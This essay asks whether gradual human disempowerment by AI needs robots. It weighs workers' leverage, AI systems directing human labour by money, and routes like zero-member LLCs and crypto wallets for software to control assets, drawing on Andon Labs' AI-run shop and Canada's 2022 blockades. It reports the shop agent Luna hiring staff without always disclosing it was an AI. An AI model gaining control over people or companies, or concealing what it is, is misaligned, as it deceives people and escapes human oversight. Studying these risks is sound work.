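# Whether robotics and physical automation are required for gradual human disempowerment

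## The question and the argument it comes from

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over roles that people now fill. Firms, ministries and publishers hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, and eventually people no longer control the institutions they live under, even though nobody has seized power. AI safety researchers had mostly worried about more abrupt scenarios, such as deliberate misuse, or AI systems that deceive their makers for a while and then take control.

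The fullest statement of the idea of gradual disempowerment dates from January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a version of it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). By October 2026, CBS News had covered it for general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

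The scenario is easiest to picture for cognitive automation, meaning AI that does work needing no body, such as planning, managing, analysing, writing and deciding. But much of the work that keeps a society running is physical. People drive trucks, repair power lines, unload ships, and serve as police and soldiers. The question is whether disempowerment requires physical automation, meaning machines that can do these jobs too, or whether it can happen while people are still doing them.

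### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately control them, as when they vote governments out, buy elsewhere or go on strike. The other is that states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and firms need staff, so both have reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when no one is pressing them to. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

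Once AI lets machines compete with people in almost every role, institutions stop depending on human work and thought, and whatever that dependence secured for people is no longer secure. Less obviously, people's deliberate control over institutions also weakens. A strike does not hurt an employer who has no use for the work, and a boycott requires customers with wages to withhold. People can still vote, but a government that could manage without its voters has fewer reasons to honour an unwelcome result.

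Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more aggressively than human staff would. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, because money affects policy and culture, which in turn affect who gets the money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even if no AI disobeys anyone. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarized the argument in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

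Wiblin raised the objection that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, who end up richer and so presumably more powerful. Duvenaud answered with the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and with kings who started out owning everything and ended up as figureheads. He conceded that this was one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. His examples do support the narrower claim that people can own something while others run it. Property rights also depend on people willing to enforce them, who at present are human police and soldiers.

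### Where the argument needs bodies

"Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) offers some support for either answer on whether robots are required. It describes AI outperforming people in "cognitive domains", and much of its argument about the economy and culture would hold if AI did only that, since software can allocate capital, run a company or fill a news feed without robots. It is less clear whether its argument about the state needs them, because that argument relies on tax, law and the security forces, and robots matter to these to quite different degrees.

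States today rely largely on taxing their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens productive and to bargain with them. Revenue from AI companies would weaken that reason, much as oil revenue does in a rentier state (one that lives mainly on such income and taxes its citizens' work very little). Much of this could happen without robots, because office jobs account for so much of the pay that rich countries tax. But states would still need the remaining manual workers for more than their taxes, because money from AI companies can buy food and fuel only if somebody grows the food and delivers the fuel.

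People could lose control of the law with little physical automation. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply statutes, the rules can become too complex and change too fast for people to follow, let alone contest. Computers can do all of this except physically enforce the rules, as a bailiff does.

The argument depends most on physical work when it comes to the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues see a basic check on the state in forces "staffed by humans capable of questioning or refusing orders", and they worry that automating those forces would remove it. Software can do some of the cognitive work, such as watching cameras, reading messages and picking out organisers, which used to take a large staff of informers and clerks. But making an arrest or firing on a crowd still takes a person or a machine on the spot. So this part of the argument does seem to require robots, unless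 police and soldiers keep obeying orders that AI systems have in effect written.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How much robots matter also depends on which kind of disempowerment is meant. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps far better off than now, but lose their share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

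Duvenaud expects a comfortable version of disempowerment to come first and possibly to last a long time. In the Wiblin interview, he pictured people living in luxury apartments, with cheap goods and excellent services, while a machine economy grows around them to hundreds or thousands of times the present size. After enough doublings, though, land or energy becomes scarce again, and a family's acre looks like a wasteful use of both. An economy that large seems hard to build without robots, so this route to absolute disempowerment probably requires physical automation. The comfortable stage before it needs much less of it.

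He also described a quicker route, through politics. Governments can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have jobs and can't spend all day blocking roads. Duvenaud argued that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but time, a state that allowed protest on present terms would collapse, so it would restrict the right to protest. People without jobs could still physically block roads, and the state would need police to remove them. Those police could be robots, but they could also be humans who follow orders, and governments have found many people willing to do that.

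### The veto held by people who carry goods and guns

The argument that robots are required rests on the old observation that rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, who can withdraw it. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces a passage in which the political theorist Hannah Arendt denied that any government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler, she argued, needs secret police and informers. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers. Her earlier essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969) repeats a forecast that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong about the timing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make much the same point about the present. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry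 out decisions and a broad workforce to keep the economy going, and that this spreads power.

An online essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, brings the point down to particular jobs. Factory workers can sabotage the machines, truck drivers can halt an economy, police can stand back while a protest topples a government, soldiers can mutiny. If every podcaster went on strike, on the other hand, nothing would happen. The essayist compresses this into a formula:

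Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in the political order if and only if it can either fight or withhold work that others need, and can also act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor, scattered and illiterate to use this leverage. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every channel. Modern France meets both conditions. Services make up about four fifths of its economy, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can paralyse the country, and the essayist concludes that office workers are in a sense free-riding on truck drivers and dockers.

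In its strongest form, this argument implies that cognitive automation alone would leave the veto intact. Even if AI did every desk job in the country, drivers could still stop food deliveries. Workers could also stop the AI itself, because data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which human crews install and deliver. Some people have wanted to preserve this dependence on human workers. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post in circulation by April 2023, lists as one possible escape a world that permits artificial general intelligence (AI able to do whatever human workers can) but forbids robotics. The poster had little faith in this escape, because a society that had failed to stop artificial general intelligence would be unlikely to ban robots. The poster also saw some irony in automation sending people back to the fields and mines to stay relevant.

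Defenders of the veto view have found some of its weaknesses. The essayist disliked the argument about France because it is so hard to falsify. It implies that democracies might look healthy until the last material worker is replaced. Free-riding also works only as long as the drivers want roughly what everyone else wants. One reader who commented on *The benevolence of the butcher* raised a more basic doubt. This reader did not believe that American democracy survives mainly because labour's share of income is 60 per cent and not zero, and thought that formal institutions matter more and that aligned AI might even strengthen them. If so, democracy could survive the loss of people's economic value, but preserving some of that value through manual jobs would also do little to protect it.

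### Directing people's bodies without replacing them

Rulers, landlords and shareholders have rarely done the physical work themselves. They got larger numbers of people to do it by paying wages, making laws, owning property and knowing things the workers did not. The argument that disempowerment does not require robotics is that AI systems could gain these same means of control, perhaps with a human owner or minister still formally in charge, while humans continue to do the physical work.

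Money is the simplest means for an AI system to direct human labour. Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that such a system could do so just by becoming wealthy and employing people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe what such employment might look like under what they call AI-directed human labour. Manual workers wear sensors (a phone with a camera and microphone would do), and AI systems monitor their work and advise them in real time. The accumulated data let those systems reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Because this requires advances only in AI cognition, Davidson and Hadshar expect it to arrive before fully robotic factories.

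Davidson and Hadshar also roughly estimate the gain, at about a tenfold increase in physical output. Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would roughly double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving into manual work as their desk jobs become obsolete would double it again. These figures are loose (they come from a research note shared for feedback), but the last one matters here because doubling the number of manual workers would also make many more people available to replace strikers. They add that AI direction may make workers more substitutable for one another, which would weaken the veto further, even without robots.

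Davidson and colleagues argue that loyal AI systems inside government could greatly increase the state's power even if none of them entered the armed forces. Surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents are mostly desk work, and they could eventually lead to a coup by the executive. But they also argue that strikes and civil disobedience might fail after a coup because AI workers would replace the people taking part, and their report assumes AI that can control robots. On this account, a ruler could get as far as a coup by commanding human workers, but would overcome the resistance that followed by replacing them.

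A milder version of this involves no coup. Duvenaud expects politicians to end up simply passing along AI advice, which will benefit everyone at first because politicians who take the advice will do their jobs better. Voters who want to slow automation will keep electing politicians who promise to, but competition with other states will prevent those politicians from keeping that promise.

Bales cautions that working for an AI system need not make anyone's life worse, and might improve it. Bales also argues that an AI system has a motive to seek power over people only in a middle range of ability, where it is able to get that power but still has something to gain from their labour or something to fear from them, and that perhaps no system will ever be in that range. But a shortage of good robots would widen the range, because an AI that plans very well but cannot do physical work has an obvious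 use for people who can. Bales allows for systems with such uneven abilities.

### Splitting the question

Some of the disagreement arises because the veto view is strongest about the power to block, while its opponents are mainly talking about the power to direct. Drivers and soldiers can block something by striking or refusing an order. Directing means deciding what happens instead. Dockers can keep a ship from unloading, but this does not let them choose what the port's owners invest in or which laws govern the harbour. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and people could lose much of that influence while still being able to close any port.

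Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. It lets a group that can block a decision give up that block in exchange for a say in the outcome. A group without leverage can still do damage, and sometimes all it wants is to prevent one particular thing.

"Required" is also ambiguous, because robots might be unnecessary for disempowerment to begin but still necessary for it to become severe or irreversible.

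The case that gradual disempowerment can begin without robots looks strong. People can lose influence just by handing their judgement over to AI, and part of this mechanism is already visible in individuals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies, none involving robots, in which sustained AI use is associated with declines in the skill, vigilance and critical thinking that people need to oversee AI systems. This evidence is early and concerns individual users, so it falls well short of showing who controls a ministry or a bank.

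How severe the disempowerment would be is less settled. It depends on whether people who can still block things manage to use that power against AI-run institutions. These are firms, agencies or armies in which AI systems make most of the decisions, whoever formally heads them.

Robots seem to matter most to whether disempowerment can be reversed. As long as humans do the essential physical work, they could in principle stop at some later date and reclaim what they had lost. To rule that out for good, an institution would have to replace the workers or keep them from ever acting together. The Soviet state, with all its surveillance, prevented collective action for decades but not permanently. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work. If so, people would have to stop work before robots could replace them,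 possibly to prevent the robots from being built, and at a time when life might be very comfortable.

### Five conditions of leverage

In the essayist's formula, leverage comes from work (or violence) plus coordination. That is a good start, but each part can fail in several ways. For example, a group can do vital work but be easy to replace, or be well organised but too poor to stop working for a week. Withholding work or refusing an order gives people leverage only if five conditions hold.

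1. The work is essential. Stopping it has to hurt someone who matters to the decision, and soon enough to count.
2. Nobody can replace the work before stocks run out. A coal strike is a race between the strikers and the coal heap. For soldiers who refuse an order, the equivalent question is whether the government can bring up another unit in time.
3. The workers can stop without ruin or punishment. They need savings, a strike fund or someone to feed them, and they need to expect that the police, the courts or their own officers will not destroy them for it.
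4. They know enough to act together. Each has to learn that others will stop too, and all of them have to understand their situation well enough to tell when stopping would work and what to ask for.
5. Someone exists who can concede. There has to be a person or body with the authority to grant the demand and a reason to prefer granting it to holding out.

Robots directly undermine the first two conditions. Cognitive automation can undermine the others even where the first still holds. AI instruction can turn a novice into a passable replacement, software can freeze a striker's accounts or flag organisers before they act, and workers who get their orders one at a time through an earpiece may never learn what the whole operation is for. The failure of the fifth condition is the strangest to imagine, because employers and governments have so far always had someone at the top, however stubborn.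 If a company's nominal head only passes on what the AI systems decide, strikers could shut the company down and still have trouble finding anyone to negotiate with.

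## An AI-run shop and a marketplace where software hires people, 2026

An AI system that can pay people to do its physical work may not need robots. Two small ventures tested this in 2026. Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) behave in real businesses. It opened a shop and put an agent called Luna in charge. A website called RentAHuman let software post paid errands for people to do.

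### How Luna ran the shop

Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watched the shop through security cameras and dealt with everyone by email and phone.

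Thirteen days after opening, the shop published a post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. According to the post, Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule without prior human approval. When a checkout tool broke, Luna asked "the Board", apparently the people at Andon Labs, to deal with it. The post lists a body among the things Luna lacks, since it cannot stock shelves or move furniture. The post is partly advertising, and its picture of an agent that rarely needs help fits poorly with what happened in August.

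Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor. Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, and explained that mentioning it in the advertisement would put off good candidates. Some applicants may therefore not have known that an AI ran the firm, and people can only refuse to work for AI-run firms if they know which firms those are.

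Scheduling went badly from the start. The day after the opening, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, put the other 999 on sale, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

A stranger failure came in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in the psychiatry service of a Boston hospital, tried to buy something from the shop. It had no price tags because, according to Shop! Association, the founders wanted customers to pick up a telephone and talk to Luna. Luna was offline that day, and the employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could easily have handed over a mug, but only the software had authority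 to make the sale, so physical control of the stock gave the employee no say in selling it.

The shop took in about $2,000 in its first weeks and had still not made a profit by August, according to The Next Web. In September a reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers there, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated the SFGate headline that the shop was "losing money fast". Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, did little better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

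These losses are weak evidence about what AI can do in business. The founders made shopping awkward on purpose, and a boutique selling $28 mugs might well fail under a human manager too. In an earlier experiment that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an agent running a small office shop lost money at first, but most of the loss-making weeks disappeared after an upgrade to its model and tools. The losses do matter for control, because Luna has been hiring people with Andon Labs' money, and an agent that cannot earn its own money can keep hiring only while somebody funds it.

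### The dismissal

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, to the company's knowledge the first time an AI boss had fired a human. By the company's account, the employee had come in late for 17 of 23 shifts, though some retellings say the employee missed those shifts altogether. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a blog post in which the company complains that the lateness left the shop closed for hours.

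Luna had written a staff handbook before the hire. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and that further lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of the agent's working memory. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but according to TechFeed it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

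The employee did not always do as Luna said, either. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time the employee announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Unlike a human manager in the room, who could have stood by the door or taken back the card, Luna could only send another message or start disciplinary proceedings, and for months it rarely did either. A co-worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the boss "a damn near non-entity".

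The case progressed only when people intervened. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and only later dismissal. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that the change followed further guidance. Luna advised breaking the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

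So it is a stretch to say that an AI fired someone. Andon Labs' question about fit was leading, and Luna's first answer was milder than the eventual outcome. The company replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that a capable model will recommend dismissal when someone presents it with the case, but it is less clear that it would raise the issue unasked. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human manager would have acted much sooner, though he warned that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals.

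The late employee did have the power to hold up the business, because the shop stayed shut until someone unlocked it in person. But Luna could then recommend a replacement from the ordinary labour market, and it hastily proposed a candidate who had missed the first interview appointment and may have been underqualified. The shop needed a human for essential work but not that particular employee, which suggests that an employer's lack of a body gives workers little leverage if plenty of other people can do the job.

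### What people still had to supply

People did a good deal that the description "AI-run shop" leaves out.

- Andon Labs signed the lease and put up the money.
- It formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that no one's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone". Its launch post added: "For now."
- People reviewed the dismissal before it took effect. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.
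- The staff opened the shop, filled the shelves and served customers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting visitors and making the place feel human.
- Permits probably needed people too, though the evidence is thin. An automatically generated summary, *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, has Luna arranging the internet connection, security system and rubbish collection but struggling with some legal permits.

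The physical work on this list is cheap and easy to buy. The lease and the formal employment are harder for an AI system to replace, because they require someone the law recognises as a party. Andon Labs also provided a safeguard that an ordinary employer might not. The Korean journalist Yu Hyeong-dong (2026) reported in AI Post that by late November the company had opened a waiting list for business owners who want its software to run their operations. Those owners may want to avoid reviewing every decision.

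### Hiring by the errand

Luna hired employees for a physical shop. RentAHuman is closer to a spot market, where people list their skills, location and price, and an AI agent can choose a person, describe a task and arrange payment. Software cannot do these tasks alone. They include collecting a parcel, photographing a place and attending an event.

The site had far more registered workers than work on offer. Registering takes a few minutes and carries no obligation. A count in February 2026 covered 303 posted tasks. About a third of them (99) had come in through channels meant for software, where a program can submit a job without anyone filling in the web form.

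Even the 99 are hard to interpret. A person can write a short script that posts a job, and an agent that controls a web browser can fill in the ordinary form, so the channel does not reveal who or what decided that the task was worth paying for. The figure of 303 also does not show how often someone accepted a posted task, did it, proved it and was paid. The count does show that software had a way to hire people by early 2026, and that it was little used compared with the number of people who had signed up.

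The large number of idle workers may matter more than the shortage of jobs to whether disempowerment requires robots, because it suggests that an AI system with money could easily find people willing to run errands. People who take one small job at a time are also in a weak position to act together, although delivery riders, who also take orders from software, have organised.

### Who owes the money

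The shop's website describes it as "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". Luna also told a Sherwood News reporter, in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, that it owned and operated the business. Legally, Luna does neither, so if it orders candles and the supplier is never paid, the supplier has a claim against Andon Labs.

Almost every US state, including California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which a program can make a binding agreement even if no individual knew of it or reviewed it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent or as the principal for whom an agent acts. An order Luna places therefore binds Andon Labs.

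Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and one side pleaded mistake. Singapore's highest court assessed that plea by what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, and it upheld the trades.

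Employment works in much the same way. Andon Labs is the employer because it engaged the staff and pays them, whatever Luna may have said in the interview. If the dismissed worker sued for wrongful dismissal, Andon Labs would be the defendant, and it could not avoid liability by pointing out that the software had recommended the dismissal. Liability can also reach the company that made the software. *From Hire to Fire*, in the University of Miami's business law review, discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over 40 sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools had helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. The court let his claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday supplied the software and was not the employer he had applied to, so the case extends responsibility beyond the employer, but only to another company.

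This protects workers as long as the company has money. A firm's owners are not normally liable for its debts, and an AI system could run a company that has almost no money. Its workers would then have a valid legal claim but nothing to collect. Human managers have long used thinly funded companies this way, but software could make it cheaper to set up and abandon them in large numbers.

### Whether an AI can own anything

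No major legal system treats an AI system as a person, so Luna cannot own the mugs or the bank balance. A company can own them, so the practical question is whether an AI could have sole control of a company.

Ordinary corporations make this difficult. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every corporate director to be human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. American limited liability companies are more flexible because their members can arrange management largely as they like. The law professor Shawn Bayern described how a program might control such a company in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person sets up the company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow the program's decisions, transfers assets to it and then withdraws as its only member. The company continues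 to exist and own the assets, and the program decides what happens to them.

It is uncertain whether this arrangement would survive a legal challenge. Under a widely used model statute, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member, and lawyers disagree about whether the founder can opt out of that rule in advance. A judge might also consider the arrangement a sham. Even if the company survived, it would still be asked to name a human. The US tax authority asks for an individual as the responsible party when it issues a company's tax number, and banks must identify a person who controls the company before they open an account.

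Cryptocurrency lets a program spend money without a bank or anyone's permission, because the program can hold the secret keys to a digital wallet. This gives it control of the money without legal title, which may be enough to pay for an errand on a site like RentAHuman. It is much less useful for a warehouse, since a warehouse has a registered owner. The program would also have no standing to sue a worker who took the money and disappeared.

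But an AI system may have little need to own anything. A human owner who signs whatever the system recommends satisfies every rule described here. The law requires a person to be involved but has no good way to check whether that person is making the decisions. Duvenaud's examples of owners who lost influence, English aristocrats and figurehead kings, also kept their legal titles.

### Who enforces a judgment

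If Andon Labs stopped paying rent, the landlord would go to court, and if the company still refused to leave, sheriff's deputies would have to go to Union Street in person to change the locks. Collecting a debt takes less physical effort. The creditor gets a court order, someone delivers it to the debtor's bank, and the bank hands over the money. Much of this is already clerical work, and a government can have accounts frozen without sending anyone to the account holder's door, as Canada did in 2022.

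Enforcing contracts requires people to be physically present mostly at the end of the process, when someone refuses to give up a building, a vehicle or a stock of goods. These cases are rare compared with the number of contracts, partly because people know that deputies will come and can use force. An AI-run firm benefits from that expectation as much as any other firm does. It can pay suppliers and collect rent from tenants without either side meeting an officer.

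This gives officers of the court the power, in principle, to block evictions. If sheriffs refused to evict people on behalf of AI-run landlords, those landlords' property rights would soon be worth much less. But a deputy can't tell from a company's name on a court order whether a person or a program runs the company, and deputies are not supposed to choose which judgments to enforce. To have this effect, refusal would have to be widespread and organised, and the officers would need some way to identify AI-run firms.

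The owner has much more direct control. Andon Labs can cancel Luna's card, overrule its decisions or close the shop at any time, without involving a deputy or judge. It would lose little by doing so, because the shop is an experiment that loses money. An owner who lived on the profits of an AI-run company and could no longer run it without the software would have the same legal right to switch the software off, but much less reason to do so.

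## Truck blockades and frozen bank accounts in Canada, 2022

In February 2022 the Canadian government had banks freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people who were blocking roads with trucks. Few democracies have used control over payments so openly against people who physically held something, in this case city streets and border crossings. The government also sent police and tow trucks within days of the first freezes, so the order of events matters in judging what ended the protest.

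### The occupation and the bridge

In mid-January 2022, Canada began requiring its truckers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or quarantine when they returned from the United States. A week later, the United States closed its land border to unvaccinated foreign drivers, so repealing the Canadian rule alone would not have let these truckers resume their old routes. Convoys opposing the rule set out for Ottawa. According to *Project NATTERJACK*, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's later review of its own response, the convoys converged on January 28, thousands of demonstrators joined them, and they occupied parts of the city centre for three weeks. Most Canadian truckers took no part and kept hauling freight. Any leverage the participants had came from where they parked their trucks rather than from withholding their work.

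RCMP analysts alerted Ottawa's police to the truck convoy on January 14. Three days later, they reported large online donations and a plan to block Parliament Hill until governments lifted all pandemic health rules. Ottawa's police still let the trucks into the city centre, expecting most of them to leave after the weekend. The warnings did not help much once heavy vehicles were parked nose to tail outside Parliament.

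On February 7 protesters also blocked the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor, Ontario, and Detroit. The bridge is a chokepoint, where a few people can stop a large flow of goods. The federal government estimated that the blockade affected about C$390 million of trade a day, the value of the goods that would normally have crossed. The actual loss was smaller because some trucks took other crossings. But car makers keep few parts in stock, so plants on both sides of the border were cutting shifts within days. Protesters also blocked smaller crossings at Coutts in Alberta, Emerson in Manitoba and on the Pacific Highway in British Columbia.

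Some of what the protesters wanted happened. Alberta announced the end of its vaccine passport on February 8, ten days into the Coutts blockade. But Saskatchewan made a similar announcement the same day, and infections were falling, so it is hard to tell how much the truck blockades influenced Alberta's decision.

Ontario responded to the bridge blockade with ordinary courts and provincial powers. On February 11 the province declared its own emergency, with penalties of up to C$100,000 and a year in prison, and a judge granted an injunction requested by car-parts makers. Police moved in the next morning. Many people drove away, officers arrested dozens of those who stayed, and traffic was crossing again by the night of February 13.

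The federal government declared a public order emergency on February 14 under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. It issued the order on bank accounts on February 15, according to the magazine Canadian Lawyer. So the blockade that did by far the most economic damage ended before any bank could freeze an account under the order. According to the RCMP review, officers had also resolved the blockades in the three western provinces before the declaration. This is slightly overstated, since the last protesters left Coutts on February 15 and Emerson on February 16, but police had made the decisive arrests at Coutts and seized a cache of guns before the declaration.

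### How the freeze worked

The Emergency Economic Measures Order applied to banks, credit unions, insurers, investment dealers, payment processors, crowdfunding sites and cryptocurrency exchanges. They had to check continuously whether they held property for a "designated person", which meant anyone taking part directly or indirectly in a prohibited blockade, whether or not they were on an official list. An institution that found such a customer had to stop all dealings with that person and report the property to the RCMP or the intelligence service. It needed no court order, and the customer could not sue it for complying.

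Banks had no good way of knowing who was in the trucks in Ottawa, so they relied on the police for names. In parliamentary testimony on March 7, the RCMP said it had passed names to financial institutions based on information from the Ottawa police and the Ontario Provincial Police (openparliament.ca, 2022). The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) describes the people on the list as "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave. The RCMP denied ever supplying a list of donors.

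Two days later, in *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022), the RCMP stressed that banks had "the onus to determine" which accounts to freeze. The police had named the person and the bank had picked the accounts, but neither took responsibility for the whole decision. A customer who wanted an account back had no obvious official to persuade. On February 21, at least four days after the first freezes, the RCMP was still working with the banks on a process for unfreezing accounts.

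The numbers were small. SupplyChainBrain's *Banks Freeze Millions in Truck Convoy Funds Under Trudeau Edict* (2022) gives the RCMP's tally as of that date:

- 57 people or companies whose names the police had disclosed
- 219 frozen financial products
- 253 Bitcoin addresses sent to cryptocurrency exchanges
- C$3.8 million held at a payment processor

According to later official figures, about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million were frozen, an amount equal to about half an hour's normal trade over the Ambassador Bridge. But the total is a poor measure of the pressure on an owner-operator who has a truck loan, a mortgage and perhaps a payroll, and suddenly cannot pay any of them.

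The government revoked the emergency on February 23, after banks had begun releasing the accounts. On May 10, RCMP deputy commissioner Michael Duheme told a parliamentary committee that the referrals to financial institutions had led to no charges (openparliament.ca, 2022). This fits the RCMP's stated purpose, which was to "strongly encourage" people to leave and to deter them from urging others to break the law. The freeze let the police put pressure on people without having to prove anything against them.

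### Finding someone to tow the trucks

Freezing a driver's bank account does not physically remove the truck. Moving a loaded tractor-trailer with locked brakes takes a heavy wrecker and a skilled operator, and only a few firms have either. In Ottawa those firms refused to come, including some that had contracts with the city. Some operators had received threats. Others sympathised with the drivers or expected to need trucking companies' business after the protest. Alberta had the same trouble at Coutts. It asked the federal government for equipment and personnel on February 5, and eventually bought its own vehicles.

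These operators delayed the police of a capital city without organising a strike, because they separately turned down the job and replacing them took time. The police were also short of officers. Ottawa's chief, Peter Sloly, asked for 1,800 more on February 7 and resigned on February 15, before most of them had gone into action.

The emergency regulations let the authorities order towing firms to tow vehicles at the market price. Anyone who refused risked up to five years in prison. It is unclear whether these powers brought the tow trucks. Evidence at the later public inquiry indicated that the Ontario Provincial Police had lined up 34 heavy tow trucks by February 13, the day before the declaration, and that the operators' main worry was who would pay if they damaged a vehicle or somebody sued. When the trucks arrived in Ottawa, their crews had covered the company names and many drivers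 hid their faces. A police order may have helped them mainly as an excuse, since drivers could tell angry customers they had no choice.

On February 18 around 2,000 officers from forces across the country began to push through the centre on foot and on horseback. They used pepper spray and broke truck windows to get drivers out. By the end of the weekend they had arrested nearly 200 people, and tow operators had hauled away dozens of vehicles.

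### Did the money or the police end it?

Supporters of the financial measures can point to people who left before police physically removed them. Reevely (2022), in *'We now have the tools to follow the money'*, reported that the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, announced on Thursday, February 17 that institutions had started to freeze accounts. She claimed that the government could now see "what is being planned in real time". Len Petkau, who owned a trucking company in Manitoba, had three trucks in Ottawa. One left that Thursday and the other two on Friday. If owners were calling their trucks home to save their companies, then control of accounts reduced the number of officers and the amount of pepper spray needed to clear the protest.

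But the police also advanced that Friday. Petkau's trucks could have left because of the threat of frozen accounts, the approaching officers or both. The same is true of almost everyone who left that week, since the government had announced both threats by then and protesters could see the police massing.

The protest had already survived losing most of its donations. The crowdfunding site GoFundMe had collected more than C$10 million and paid out about C$1 million before it closed the campaign on February 4. On February 10 an Ontario court froze the money raised on a second site, GiveSendGo. The trucks stayed for another week. Supporters on the street brought food, cash and cans of diesel, none of which had to pass through a bank. Freezing a driver's own account is harsher than cutting off donations, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that people can occupy a street for some time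 with very little money.

The freeze probably thinned the crowd and made the police operation easier, but it did not break the protest without force. The people whom police dragged out of their cabs that weekend had stayed on after the freezing began. In Windsor, police had reopened the bridge with an injunction and arrests, without using emergency powers over bank accounts. The Ottawa site was larger and had many more heavy trucks, so the same methods might not have worked there.

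### The inquiry and the courts

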